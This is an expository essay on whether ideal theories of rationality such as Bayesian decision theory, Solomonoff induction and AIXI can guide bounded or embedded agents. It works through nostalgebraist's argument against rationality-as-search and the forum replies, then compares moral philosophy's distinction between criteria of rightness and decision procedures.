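# Whether theories of ideal rationality can be constrained to the same limits as the agents they judge

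## Ideal theories of rationality and the agents they are applied to

A theory of ideal rationality describes how a reasoner without some of the usual limits on time, memory or computing power would form beliefs and choose actions. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use such theories to define good reasoning, and often to judge real reasoners, who fall short of it. The best known is Bayesian decision theory, in which an agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be, revises those probabilities as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the highest expected utility.

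*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice for which this account gives no usable guidance. One option pays the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is either 1 or 0. The other pays 0.6 for certain. Nobody knows a way to guess the nth binary digit of π better than chance in fewer than roughly n steps. A computer doing 10^18 steps a second would need about 10^82 seconds for this one, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. It seems sensible to treat the digit as a coin flip, worth 0.5, and take the 0.6. But the only instruction that follows from Bayesian decision theory is to compute the digit, then take the bet if it is 1 and the 0.6 if it is 0, which is correct but impossible to carry out.

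Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, observed that a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computing costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without falling into paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking called the problem "entirely general". For example, the theory also requires someone planning a delivery route through many cities, or deciding whether to trust a cipher, to solve a hard mathematical problem perfectly before acting.

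### Standards and guides

A *strategy* is a complete procedure that turns observations into predictions or actions, including any deliberation along the way. For example, "Calculate for an hour, act on the digit if it turns up, and otherwise take the 0.6" is a single strategy. A strategy is *feasible* for an agent if the agent can run it within its limits, so searching a million chess positions before each move is feasible for a phone but not for a person.

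No one can feasibly follow the instruction "Compute the digit", but it is still useful for evaluating choices. If someone did learn that the digit was a 1, they could use the Bayesian rule to identify exactly the mistake of the agent who took the 0.6 and missed out on 0.4. A norm for evaluating what an agent does, whether or not the agent could apply it, is a *standard*. A *guide* is a norm that the agent can use to decide what to do. For the bet on π, the Bayesian rule works well as a standard, but the agent can't use it as a guide.

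The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* has much the same distinction, between theories that endorse a standard for thought and action and theories meant to provide recommendations. Its first example, from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, is the norm that a person's beliefs should be consistent. Just 140 logically independent beliefs allow about 1.4 × 10^42 combinations of true and false, which an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check. Some epistemologists conclude that full consistency is the wrong standard. Others reply that human limits are irrelevant to what perfect reasoning would be.

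### Three ideals and the limits they leave out

Bayesian decision theory has a simple core. For each action a, the agent multiplies the value of the outcome in each possible state of the world, U(a, s), by the probability of that state, P(s), and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the largest total. The trouble with π comes from the rules that P has to obey. They give every logical truth probability 1 and every logical falsehood probability 0, and a claim about a digit of π is one or the other. So the agent must already be certain of the digit, and "one half" is not a belief that the theory permits. The name for this assumption is *logical omniscience*: the agent knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it believes. It may be ignorant of the weather or of the next card, but never of a theorem. The limit that drops out here is the cost of deduction. (Storing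 and updating probabilities over a large space of possible worlds is expensive too, and Oesterheld and colleagues remark that this is practical only where the environment is small or highly structured.)

Bayesian decision theory also leaves open where the probabilities should start. Ray Solomonoff proposed an answer in the 1960s that now goes by the name of *Solomonoff induction*. Imagine a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it a program written by coin flips. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, so short programs are far likelier than long ones. The starting probability of a string of data x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x:

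M(x) = the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The predicted probability that the next bit after x is 1 is M(x1) divided by M(x), where x1 is the string x with a 1 on the end. This amounts to a weighted average of the predictions of all the programs that could have generated the data so far. Suppose the data are 0101010101, a 30-bit program prints alternating digits forever, and a 45-bit program prints the same ten digits and then only ones. The shorter program has 2^15, or 32,768, times the weight of the longer one, so the prediction heavily favours another 0.

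The scheme is a *mixture*, a predictor that averages the predictions of many others and shifts weight towards those that have predicted well. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) derives in a few lines a limit on how far any of these members can outperform it. A predictor's loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The mixture's *regret* against a member, its total loss minus the member's total loss, never exceeds −log w, where w is the member's starting weight. A member with starting weight 2^−30 can therefore beat the mixture by at most 30 bits in total, on a sequence of any length. Since the members include every predictor that a computer could run, no computable predictor's lead over the mixture can grow without limit.

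The mixture, however, is not computable. Running more programs for longer will eventually make the estimates of each prediction settle, but no computation can establish when they are close enough. Logical omniscience ignores the resources that computing takes, while Solomonoff induction ignores the more basic limit that a computer must be able to run the predictor at all, however much time it has.

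*AIXI*, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends the idea from prediction to action. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter co-wrote, describes informally how AIXI works. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight, as Solomonoff did, and updates the weights based on what it observes. For each available action, it considers every possible response from the environment, the best action after each response, and so on up to its planning horizon. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with those weights, though another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

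AIXI is incomputable too, and it considers only computable environments, so none of its hypotheses contains AIXI. It therefore cannot regard itself as part of the world or recognise a second AIXI there. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a "Cartesian dualist" for this reason, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating him. AIXI thus leaves out the fact that a real agent is part of the world, as well as the agent's computational limits.

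### Agents inside the world

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant built a research programme around *embedded agents*, which are part of the world they reason about. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts such an agent, Emmy, with Alexei, who plays a video game. Alexei sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be. He never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Emmy lives in the world she acts on, with no clean boundary where observations come in and actions go out. She can reason about herself and alter herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Like any embedded agent, she is part of the world and therefore smaller than it, with limited time, memory and computation.

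Much of the problem with the Bayesian picture is the size of the models it requires. Bayesian learning begins with a large stock of possible worlds and discards those that the evidence contradicts. Emmy cannot store even one of them in full detail, because a complete model of her world would include a complete model of Emmy, which would take up all her memory. The existing proofs about AIXI don't help her much either. The regret bound on its predictions holds whatever the world is like, but the known optimality results for its actions assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. One of these results is that AIXI gets the maximum expected reward if its environment really comes from its own prior, which Demski and Garrabrant describe as "fairly trivial" because it is nearly the definition of AIXI.

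They would instead like a theory of rational belief for agents like Emmy, with foundations "similarly as strong as the foundations Bayesianism provides for dualistic agents", not a program. They imagine a programmer complaining to a theorist colleague that nobody could ever run the theorist's model. They side with the theorist, because the point of such a model is to understand something that will also matter for the things people do run. They object to AIXI because an embedded agent's problems are different in kind from the one AIXI solves, so an approximation to AIXI that needed less computation would not solve them either.

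Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) have since advanced some of that programme in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They construct agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations, so each hypothesis describes a whole universe that includes the agent. This places Alexei inside his game but does not limit his computing power. The most general version relies on reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets idealised machines answer questions about machines of their own kind. Wyeth and Hutter identify unbounded computation as the serious limitation of an earlier AIXI variant that uses the same device.

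Demski and Garrabrant's wish first appeared in *Embedded World-Models*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, published on 2 November 2018. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist replied in a comment on the forum version, and by 4 November had turned the comment into a post, *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* The reply goes further than calling AIXI impractical. Nostalgebraist argues that one cannot reasonably want a theory "like this, except for embedded agents", because theories of this type get their content from a search over everything that agents could feasibly do, and the agents could not feasibly carry out that search themselves. A theory meant to guide embedded agents would have to be "constrained in the same ways the agents are", which would make it a very different sort of theory.

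Nobody can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI to see whether this is right, so it helps to have a case small enough to work by hand. Pierre-Simon Laplace supplied one. Watch a sequence of binary outcomes, and suppose that k of the first n were ones. *Laplace's rule* is to predict that the next outcome is a one with probability

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

Before any data, the rule gives a probability of 1/2. After seven ones in ten observations, it gives 8/12, or two thirds. Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise, in an example quoted in *The sun always rises?* (2009). He counted 1,826,213 days in five thousand years of history, with a sunrise on every one, and put the odds on another at 1,826,214 to one.

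Laplace's rule is a mixture, like Solomonoff induction, but over a much simpler set of predictors. Each predictor in the set has a fixed number θ between 0 and 1 and predicts a one with probability θ every time, regardless of past outcomes. The mixture starts with equal weight on every θ. After k ones in n outcomes, the weight on θ is proportional to θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k), and the weighted average of the θ's is exactly (k + 1)/(n + 2). Although the average covers infinitely many predictors, computing it takes only two counters and a division, so a child could do it with a pencil. The rule is not a member of the set it averages over, because its prediction changes with the data and every member's prediction is fixed.

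If nostalgebraist is right, a theory of ideal rationality that shares the limits of the agents it judges can offer them guidance in two ways. It can search a space so weak that some feasible strategy lies outside it, as Laplace's rule lies outside the fixed predictors. Or it can derive its advice by some method other than searching through everything the agent could do.

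## The argument that searching every feasible strategy yields no feasible advice

Nostalgebraist objects to a method of building theories of ideal rationality, and he thinks most of the theories he has met follow it. The theorist starts with the strategies that agents can carry out, and notes that an agent's observations are some evidence about which of them work. She then defines ideal behaviour as whatever an agent would do if it could search all of these strategies and follow the ones that work best. (Most theories take a weighted average instead of a single best strategy, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Such behaviour is bound to be good, almost trivially, because the search includes the best strategy. No agent could carry out the search, but the theorist doesn't mind, because she only set out to describe an ideal.

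Call the collection of strategies S, the *search space*. The *search rule*, R, is "find the strategies in S that do best on the evidence, and follow them". In steps, the argument is:

1. S contains every strategy that is feasible for the agent.
2. R is a search through S, followed by doing what the best strategies do.
3. R is usually not in S, because the search takes more than the agent has.
4. Any search that the agent can run is itself a feasible strategy, so it is already a single member of S.
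5. So the only thing R adds to the members of S is a search that no such agent can run.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Averaging several models and penalising complicated ones are probably good habits for a reasoner, but a reasoner can't learn them from Solomonoff induction, even though it does both. A computer that averages twenty models and penalises the complicated ones is running one program, which is already among the programs that Solomonoff induction averages over. Solomonoff induction can add only the benefit of averaging in a way that no computer can.

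### A budget of 100 steps

Suppose a machine may spend 100 steps on each prediction, and S is the set of 1,000 programs that always finish within that limit. To follow R, the machine would run all 1,000 on the observations so far, see which had predicted best, and use that program's next prediction. Running them can take 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 steps, a thousand times the limit, so the machine can't follow R.

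The machine's designer might try a more modest search. She picks nine promising programs, has the machine simulate each for 10 steps, and leaves the last 10 steps for choosing among their answers. This takes 9 × 10 + 10 = 100 steps, which is within the machine's limit. But any program that finishes in 100 steps was already one of the 1,000, so this search was too, say as program 612. Being a search gives it no advantage under R. R selects the program with the best record, even if that is program 40, which just repeats the last observation.

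So the designer learns very little from R. She can't conclude that the machine should search, because whether searching is worthwhile within 100 steps depends on how well the programs that search have done. She also can't tell whether the machine should simulate nine programs or three. To find out, she would need to know which of the 1,000 programs does best, and determining that by R's method takes 100,000 steps.

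A *point* is a member of S, and a *non-point* strategy is a feasible strategy that is not in S. nostalgebraist concludes that R can have feasible implications only if there is a non-point strategy. If S contains every feasible strategy, there are none, and "rationality-as-search has no feasible implications".

This condition is necessary, but he does not show that it is sufficient, and it isn't. Deleting program 7 from S leaves a feasible strategy outside the space, but searching the other 999 programs can still take 99,900 steps. If S instead contains only "always predict 0" and "always predict 1", keeping score is easy, and the rule that follows the current leader is a non-point, since it can switch. But on the sequence 010101..., that rule gets at least half its predictions wrong, while a trivial program that predicts the opposite of the last bit gets nearly all of them right. For R to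 be a useful guide, the machine must be able to run R or something close to it, and S must contain a strategy worth following.

### Three theories that are supposed to fit

In Solomonoff induction, S is the set of all computable predictors, and R, the mixture over all of them, is not computable. *Embedded Agency* similarly notes that AIXI considers only computable environments, while the agent itself is "made out of a different sort of stuff".

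Nostalgebraist's other clear case is logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved or refuted yet, such as a claim about a remote digit of π. Its S is limited to strategies that run in polynomial time, so their number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Its R takes longer than that, but a computer can run it. Both are much weaker than Solomonoff's, and still no strategy in S can carry out R, so his argument doesn't depend on anything uncomputable.

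He is less sure about Bayesian decision theory with logical omniscience. He says a finite agent can handle a finite list of hypotheses, but generally not the full Boolean algebra over them, which is every claim one can build from them with "and", "or" and "not". Ten independent yes-or-no hypotheses allow 2^10 = 1,024 complete descriptions of how things stand. Each claim corresponds to a set of those descriptions, so there are 2^1,024 different claims, or about 1.8 × 10^308. An agent only needs to store the probabilities of the 1,024 complete descriptions, which determine the probabilities of all the other claims. But with 300 hypotheses, even the complete descriptions outnumber the atoms in the observable universe.

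He adds that this case fits his schema less well than the other two, but doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that a Boolean algebra is a collection of claims, which aren't compared by their track records as strategies are. The omniscient Bayesian agent must do an impossible amount of deduction, but the theory doesn't require it to search through its own possible procedures. The argument is stronger for Solomonoff induction and logical induction.

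### The hydration theory

In the discussion under his post, nostalgebraist said he was trying to formalise a feeling that these theories add a "redundant step" to something that is already sufficient, as if someone took a decision theory and appended the rule "take the actions this theory says to take". Because nobody would be fooled by that example, he offered a sillier one whose emptiness is slightly less obvious: "do the most rational thing, and also, remember to stay hydrated".

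Most rational behaviour conforms to the hydration theory, because drinking enough water is usually sensible. Each time a runner drinks plenty and finishes a race well, a supporter can count it as another success for the theory. But "do the most rational thing" already recommends drinking the water, so the hydration part deserves no credit. He admits that the comparison doesn't quite match his schema. One difference is that people can follow the advice to drink water, but nobody can follow R. Both still get credit for good behaviour they did nothing to produce.

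If serious ideals are like this, he would expect them to explain practical methods after the fact and to generate few new ones. He thinks this has happened in machine learning. Engineers often combine several models or penalise complicated ones, and a Bayesian can interpret both practices as averaging over some base space of models. Most of the excitement, however, has been about the base spaces, and he writes that "we didn't get neural networks from Bayesian first principles."

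One commenter thought the record was more mixed, because modern computational Bayesian methods look more like attempts to salvage something practical from an impractical ideal. The commenter also found "computationally bounded Bayes", with extra operations for adding and removing hypotheses, a promising description of human thinking. It would allow for someone giving an idea no probability simply because they hadn't thought of it. Nostalgebraist replied that practical lore usually comes before theory. Occam's razor came before Solomonoff, and people changed their minds in response to surprising evidence long before anyone wrote down a formula for it.

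He has the history right, but a formal ideal that turns up late could still lead to methods that nobody would have found from the lore alone. The hydration theory is a good warning against giving an ideal credit too easily. Whether a particular ideal deserves credit depends on how people actually found the methods.

### Hypotheses and strategies

Some of the replies challenge the description of S. A commenter on the original thread insisted that Solomonoff induction only observes and predicts, and has no set of strategies or rule for selecting one. It averages over models of the world, weighting each by how likely it is to be right, not by how well anything has performed.

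For prediction, this is a difference in wording. A hypothesis in Solomonoff's mixture gives a probability for the next bit after any string of bits, so it is also a strategy for predicting. The weights are also the same whether they are read as degrees of belief or as track records. After some data, a hypothesis has a weight proportional to its starting weight times the probability it gave to those data. Suppose hypotheses A and B start with equal weights, and the ten bits observed had probability 2^−10 according to A and 2^−4 according to B. B now has 2^6 = 64 times A's weight. A Bayesian will interpret that as odds of 64 to 1 that B is the right model. Someone comparing track records will get the same 64 from the 6-bit difference between A's loss of 10 bits and B's loss of 4.

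The objection is more serious for AIXI, whose mixture is over environments. An environment isn't something an agent can do, and AIXI doesn't pick among ways of acting by checking how each has done so far. It works out which action has the highest expected reward. To fit AIXI into the schema, one has to reword R as "follow the strategy with the highest expected reward, given the evidence". The other steps then go through much as before, since any planning that a real agent can do is still part of some feasible strategy, and AIXI's full calculation is not. (There is now a variant of AIXI that keeps a mixture over ways of acting as well as one over environments, and its estimates of what each action is worth converge to AIXI's. So the rewording may not be much of a stretch.)

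Another reply challenges the claim that R is usually not in S. Solomonoff's mixture belongs to the enumerable semimeasures, a wider class than the computable predictors. A program can approximate their probabilities from below, but there may be no way to compute how close the approximation is. The mixture averages over every member of this class and is itself a member, so the commenter pointed out that Solomonoff induction can be compared with predictors that are not strictly weaker. That is correct, and it is consistent with the claim that R is "usually" outside S. But it doesn't give an agent a rule it can use, because the class is wider only by including predictors that no computer can run, and the mixture is one of them. The commenter agreed that Solomonoff induction still fails as a theory for embedded agents. A feasible rule that belonged to the space it searches would seriously damage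 the argument, but a diagonal argument rules this out for ordinary computable predictors.

### Limited resources and embeddedness

One commenter doubted that the post had much to do with embeddedness, because an agent like AIXI could be part of a world that contains uncomputable things. The commenter thought the post showed only that AIXI is a poor model of anything with limited resources, embedded or not.

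Nostalgebraist answered that the same pattern would reappear one level up. If the world contains uncomputable agents, S has to include uncomputable strategies. AIXI, which only deals with computable ones, is then no longer optimal, and a rule that searched the larger space would not be AIXI. The commenter then brought up work with reflective oracles, in which AIXI-like agents reach an equilibrium with one another and no further level is needed. Nostalgebraist granted that this was very relevant and new to him. He suggested that people who ask for "a theory of rationality for embedded agents" may want either a theory with consequences for agents as powerful as its own ideal agent, or one with consequences for agents of arbitrarily low power. An idealised agent with an oracle can satisfy the first request, but it doesn't explain why a real robot is well or badly designed.

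The commenter seems to be right about what Nostalgebraist's argument depends on. None of its five steps includes the premise that the agent is part of its world. If the machine with 100 steps watched its world through a screen, searching 1,000 programs would still take it up to 100,000 steps. The argument also applies to plenty of agents that nobody would describe as embedded, such as a chess program with a clock. Embeddedness matters here mainly because it explains why the limits exist. Some failures of embeddedness would not be fixed by more computing power, and the argument doesn't cover those. Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove that such failures occur in a variant of AIXI that has unlimited computing power and models its own actions along with its observations.

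### Searches that an agent can run

Several people pointed out that searching works. One of them, who found the post broadly right, gave the example of metaheuristics, which are general-purpose methods for finding good solutions when an exact method would take too much computation. A metaheuristic has access to the whole space of strategies but samples and evaluates only a few. A familiar example is neural architecture search, in which a program tries out designs for neural networks. The commenter thought this looked like a softer form of R, with the same core of thinking about a problem while also thinking about how one is thinking.

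The resemblance is real, and step four allows for it. A program that draws nine of the 1,000 at random and tries each briefly is itself one of the 1,000, just as program 612 is. If it does well, that is because of which programs it tends to draw, how long it tries each, and when it stops. R doesn't specify any of these, because under R there is no need to sample. Metaheuristics are good evidence that searching is often a good idea for agents with small budgets, but much weaker evidence that anyone learned how to search from a theory that assumes an unlimited budget.

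Another commenter suspected that the more general a problem is, the more its solution has to resemble brute-force search, so that the best approach might be "some sort of bounded search over simpler strategies", plus a great deal of computing power. Nostalgebraist said this might well be true, but that he wasn't discussing which algorithms to use. What bothered him was an instruction to optimise over every procedure one could ever carry out, including every procedure for optimising. (A third person argued from poker that the larger space is hard to avoid. A player needs a model of her opponents, who have a model of her, and theirs has to allow for how she goes about looking for strategies.)

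His own conclusion permits a stronger claim about the search over simpler strategies than the one he made. If S contains only the simpler strategies, a search over them can be feasible and still lie outside S. Program 612 is a point in the space of 1,000 programs, but not in the space of the nine it simulates. The theory "try these nine and go with the best" would give the machine advice it could follow. The same is true of a commenter's example of a biased coin, where simply watching the flips and estimating the chance of heads converges on the right answer. This is essentially Laplace's rule, which works as advice because its search space is so limited. But somebody has to choose the nine programs, or decide that the coin has a fixed bias, and a search over the small space can't check that choice.

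### Planning done by someone else

Real agents sometimes act on a search that something else has done. A commenter described a system that spends all night working out efficient routes for mail truck drivers to follow in the morning. He thought a definition of intelligence shouldn't be built around the special case of thinking and acting at the same time. Nostalgebraist didn't see how this engaged with his argument.

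The argument assumes that whoever does the searching has the same limits as whoever follows the result. Suppose the driver's computer has 100 steps for each decision and the depot has 100,000 steps overnight. The depot can run all 1,000 of the driver's programs on yesterday's records and leave a note saying "use program 612". The driver can follow that note, even though it contains the result of searching everything the driver could feasibly do. Feasibility therefore depends on the agent, and advice from a search can be usable if it comes from someone with more computing steps available.

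This doesn't help the depot with its own decisions. It could have spent its 100,000 steps in a huge number of other ways, such as testing fewer programs on more of the records, and it can't search them all. If we count the depot and the driver as a single agent, the argument applies to that agent exactly as it did to the machine. The depot also couldn't know what traffic the driver would meet this morning when it chose program 612, so any adjustment to that traffic has to come from the program.

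### What a ranking contains

The most sweeping reply in the thread was that formal theories matter whether or not anyone can run them. The commenter parodied the post as saying, "We don't need fluid dynamics, we just need airplanes!" He pointed out that no lossless method can compress every possible file, yet people zip files every day and the theory of compression is not a waste of time. He also gave a case in which an ideal helps with design. Working out how a depth camera is moving through a scene is very hard using the ideal formal description directly, but an algorithm that needs little computation is enough if one assumes that two successive scans differ mainly by simple geometric transformations. When the system later goes wrong, the engineer knows to start by checking the assumptions that made the problem tractable.

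That is a good use for an ideal. But the ideal here is an exact statement of a geometry problem, and it didn't come from searching every program the camera's computer could run. Nostalgebraist replied that fully general theories can be valuable even when nobody can apply them directly. He was arguing only that one type of general theory lacks one type of practical value that people sometimes expect from it.

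Even for that type of theory, he overstates his case when he writes that the only things to learn from R are "things which can't fit into a practical strategy". R contains an instruction to search S, but it also presupposes a ranking of S, since some strategies have to count as better than others. The argument shows that the instruction is useless to the agent, but not that the ranking is uninformative. "Program 612 predicts sequences of this kind better than program 40" is a claim about two feasible programs. It might be false, and a designer who learned that it was true would have a reason to install program 612. She could find out without running all 1,000 programs, since a proof might settle it, or she could test the two side by side for at most 200 steps per prediction.

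Nostalgebraist could answer that the ranking comes from the measure of success and the evidence, not from R. He may be right, but the theories he criticises include a measure of success, so it seems odd not to count it as part of them. His argument still holds for a machine that has started on its 100 steps and has no time to consult a ranking. The designer, who chooses the machine's program beforehand, is in a much better position to use one.

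## Whether a norm must be one its subject can follow

Nostalgebraist wanted a theory for embedded agents to be "constrained in the same ways the agents are", by which he could have meant at least three things. The agent might need to be able to perform the act the theory recommends, to run the procedure that finds that act, or to tell, within her limits, that she is complying.

A chess player may be able to make the best move without being able to work out in time which move it is. Suppose Magda has one minute left for her move and 40 legal moves. One of them, a rook sacrifice, wins by force, and no other move does better than a draw. She needs about five minutes to work out whether any one move wins, so checking all 40 would take 200 minutes. She knows from experience that exchanging queens leads to a draw.

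Under the norm "play a winning move if there is one", Magda can certainly perform the act, since she only has to move the rook. Being able to perform the act is a very weak requirement in the theory of rationality. AIXI's actions may be as ordinary as pressing a button, and anyone can accept a bet on a digit of π.

Magda can't find the winning move, though she could easily follow a procedure that produces it. The procedure is "sacrifice the rook", and it takes no thought. If it were enough that some feasible procedure leads to the right act, this norm would pass again, and so would nearly every other. The requirement only excludes anything interesting if it covers the whole route from the norm to the act. Magda has to be able to start from the norm and what she already knows, and arrive at a move within the minute.

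She might also sacrifice the rook on a hunch, and so comply with the norm without being able to tell. If her norm is instead "look at checks and captures for 50 seconds, then play the best move you have found", she can follow it and can see that she is following it.

The norm "of all the ways of thinking that fit into a minute, use the one that wins most often" is an awkward case in between. Magda can use this way of thinking, by definition, and may already do so out of habit. But she has no way to tell, and if she isn't using it, the norm doesn't help her switch.

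### "Ought" and "can"

The usual argument for limiting norms to what people can do starts from the ethical principle that "ought" implies "can". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Abe, who is under a ten-ton truck, and Beth, who is nearby. Beth can't lift the truck, so it seems wrong to say that she ought to, although perhaps she ought to phone for help. The same argument applies to reasoning. Nobody can check all her beliefs for consistency or believe every logical truth, so it is false that people ought to. The philosopher Paul Thagard accordingly held that epistemic principles should not demand inferences beyond "the general psychological abilities of human beings".

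Many evaluations don't work this way, however. A grandmaster can rightly call Magda's queen exchange a mistake, even if he knows that no player of her strength would have found the sacrifice in a minute. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee made this point about belief in 1985. The encyclopedia fills in one of their cases with a mother called Belinda, who is psychologically unable to assess the evidence that shows her son is guilty of a crime. Her evidence still seems to support believing that he is guilty. Feldman and Conee also mention teachers whose standard for an "A" is out of reach for most students, and standards of artistic excellence that no normal person can meet. The encyclopedia describes these two examples as weaker, because somebody can presumably meet the standard. A chess engine would likewise find the sacrifice at once, but it is hard to see why that should matter, since exchanging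 queens would have been just as much of a mistake before there were engines.

It isn't clear that the principle "ought implies can" favours modest norms. Huber argues in *Belief First* that it makes epistemology, so far as it is normative, a study of what ideal agents should believe. His ideal agents have no computational limits and already believe every logical truth. Someone who is surer of what rationality demands than of who is subject to it can use the principle to restrict who the demands apply to without weakening them.

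Carr (2022) explains in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* why both sides can sound right. On a standard account of "ought" in linguistics, someone ought to do whatever she does in the best possibilities left open by the circumstances the speaker treats as fixed. In Carr's example, Kerry ought to return her library books by 6:00. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. The two statements are compatible because only the second treats her lateness as fixed. Similarly, Magda ought to have sacrificed the rook, but given that she had only a minute, she ought to have exchanged queens.

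The parallel isn't exact, though, because Kerry can't reach the library by 6:00, while Magda could still win with a lucky guess. Holding the time on her clock fixed doesn't remove the winning move from her options. To get the advice about queens, one has to rank ways of choosing a move by how they tend to turn out, instead of ranking the moves. "Ought implies can" doesn't determine which ranking to use. It requires only that an agent be able, in some sense, to do what she ought to do, and for Magda, being able to reach the rook might be enough.

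### Criteria of rightness and decision procedures

Moral philosophers face a similar problem with act-utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if and only if no alternative would have better consequences. Critics objected that nobody could live by it. In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) replied that the critics had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions.

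Bales (1973) makes the same case in a Polish article, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, and goes through the objections. One is that someone who stops to compare the consequences of rescuing a drowning man with those of every alternative will let him drown. A worse problem is that calculating is also an act. An agent choosing between A and B has a third option, C, which is to calculate, and a fourth, D, which is to work out whether to calculate, and so on for ever. Nostalgebraist had much the same complaint about optimising over every procedure. Bales accepts that this may be a hopeless way to make decisions, but it can still be true that the right acts are those with the best consequences.

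He compares ethical theory to physics. People in a burning building who stop to calculate whether they would survive a jump will die in the fire, but nobody concludes that Newton's laws are useless. With a true account of rightness, people could at least know what to look for and measure how well their rules of thumb work. The good rules would be the ones that lead to more right acts when people accept them. Similarly, "play a winning move" is no use to Magda at the board, but her coach can use it between games to choose a rule that would help her. He can run a few hundred positions through an engine and count how often a player would find the win by looking at checks and captures first.

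Bales showed that a criterion can be true without being usable. Some philosophers still think that an unusable moral theory is a bad one, and Holly Smith has done the most to work out what being usable would involve. Smith (2012), in *Using Moral Principles to Guide Decisions*, begins with a puzzle that Bales noticed. However ignorant an agent is, she can always derive the instruction "perform the act that would maximize utility" from utilitarianism. This is no more helpful than telling Magda to play the winning move. On Smith's definition, roughly, an agent can use a principle if

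- the principle prescribes acts because they have some feature F;
- she believes of some particular act that she could perform it;
- she believes that this act would have F; and
- if she accepted that the principle prescribes acts with F and wanted to derive a prescription from it, these beliefs would lead her to one.

Magda fails the third condition. She knows that she could sacrifice the rook, but she doesn't believe that it wins.

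A principle can guide a person's decision even when the beliefs they use to apply it are false. Smith's example is John, whose principle is to give his wife a card on their wedding anniversary and on no other day. He decides to give her a card today because he thinks it is their anniversary, which is actually next week. His principle has guided his decision, even though the decision doesn't conform to it. In her 2018 book *Making Morality Work*, Smith therefore separates a weak demand, that agents be able to use a moral theory as John uses his principle, from a strong one, that the beliefs they rely on also be true. According to Graham's (2019) review of the book, she concludes that no plausible moral theory can meet the strong demand.

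Uncertainty is harder for her than error, because an uncertain agent may lack the beliefs that even the weak demand requires. In *Moral Decision Guides*, Smith (2022) gives the example of Katya, a mayor who wants to cut her city's budget in the least damaging way but doesn't know whether that means cutting education or public transport. Smith proposes a theory with two levels. The top level states what is right, and below it is a ranked list of decision guides, which starts with the criterion of rightness itself, continues with maximising expected value, and ends with a guide that permits anything. The agent follows the highest guide she can use. Magda's list might run from "play a winning move" through "play the move with the best expected result" to "exchange queens when in doubt".

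But an agent can also be unsure how to rank the guides. Smith adds precepts for ranking them, then maxims for ranking the precepts, and so on upwards until the agent reaches something she is sure of. She admits that someone who is uncertain at every level gets no guidance, but expects such cases to be rare. Graham suspects that people become less certain as the questions become more abstract. He seems to be right, and going up the levels also takes time, which Magda doesn't have. (Clarke-Doane (2021), in *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism*, argues that no moral theory is usable by everyone, even among agents who know all the normative facts.)

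Graham would rather say that agents who can't use a true moral theory are themselves deficient. He also thinks Smith's definition is too strict. If a button has a 50% chance of increasing utility and otherwise does nothing, a utilitarian who presses it has surely used her theory, even though she isn't certain it will help. That seems correct, but the button is an easy case because pressing it can't do any harm, whereas Magda loses the game if she sacrifices her rook and is wrong.

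### In defence of norms that nobody meets

Ideal epistemology studies what a reasoner without cognitive limits would believe. Its critics say it is pointless because if everyone always violates its norms, those norms don't distinguish a careful scientist from a conspiracy theorist. Carr answers with the example of a library. Someone with an overdue book can no longer be a perfect patron, but the rules still apply to her. She has to pay the fine, and if she doesn't, she has to answer the collections agency's calls. The norms of rationality may have the same structure. Ideally, people would revise their beliefs in light of all their evidence. If they can't remember all of it, they should use what they do remember.

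This shows that ideal norms can belong to a system that also helps people who fall short. But the library had to write the rule about fines separately, because it doesn't follow from the rule about due dates. Carr accepts that the ideal rules describe only the top of the ranking. She also takes seriously Amartya Sen's remark that a hiker can compare two mountains without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world. She studies the top mainly because she thinks evaluations are independent of convention and context only there. If she's right, the ideal is the most fundamental standard, but it still doesn't give Magda a way to use her minute. Following it halfway could be worse than ignoring it, since a player who sacrifices the rook and then misses the next move has lost a rook for nothing.

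Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, defends the most demanding ideal. Smithies thinks ideal rationality really does require logical omniscience, while many people treat that requirement as a harmless simplification, like letting the number of animals vary continuously in an ecological model. Ideal standards, unlike ordinary ones, make no allowances for human limits, so someone can be rational by ordinary standards and still fall short of the ideal.

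Richard Foley objected that if every gap in a person's logic counts against her ideal rationality, every gap in her knowledge of the world should count too, and nobody believes that. Smithies replies that someone can remain perfectly rational if a demon deceives her about the world around her, but not if it convinces her that contradictions are true. David Christensen argued for a version of this asymmetry, which fits the chess case quite well, in 2004. The rules and the position in front of Magda entail that the sacrifice wins, so by ideal standards she has reasoned imperfectly if she doubts it, but not if she fails to foresee that her opponent will faint.

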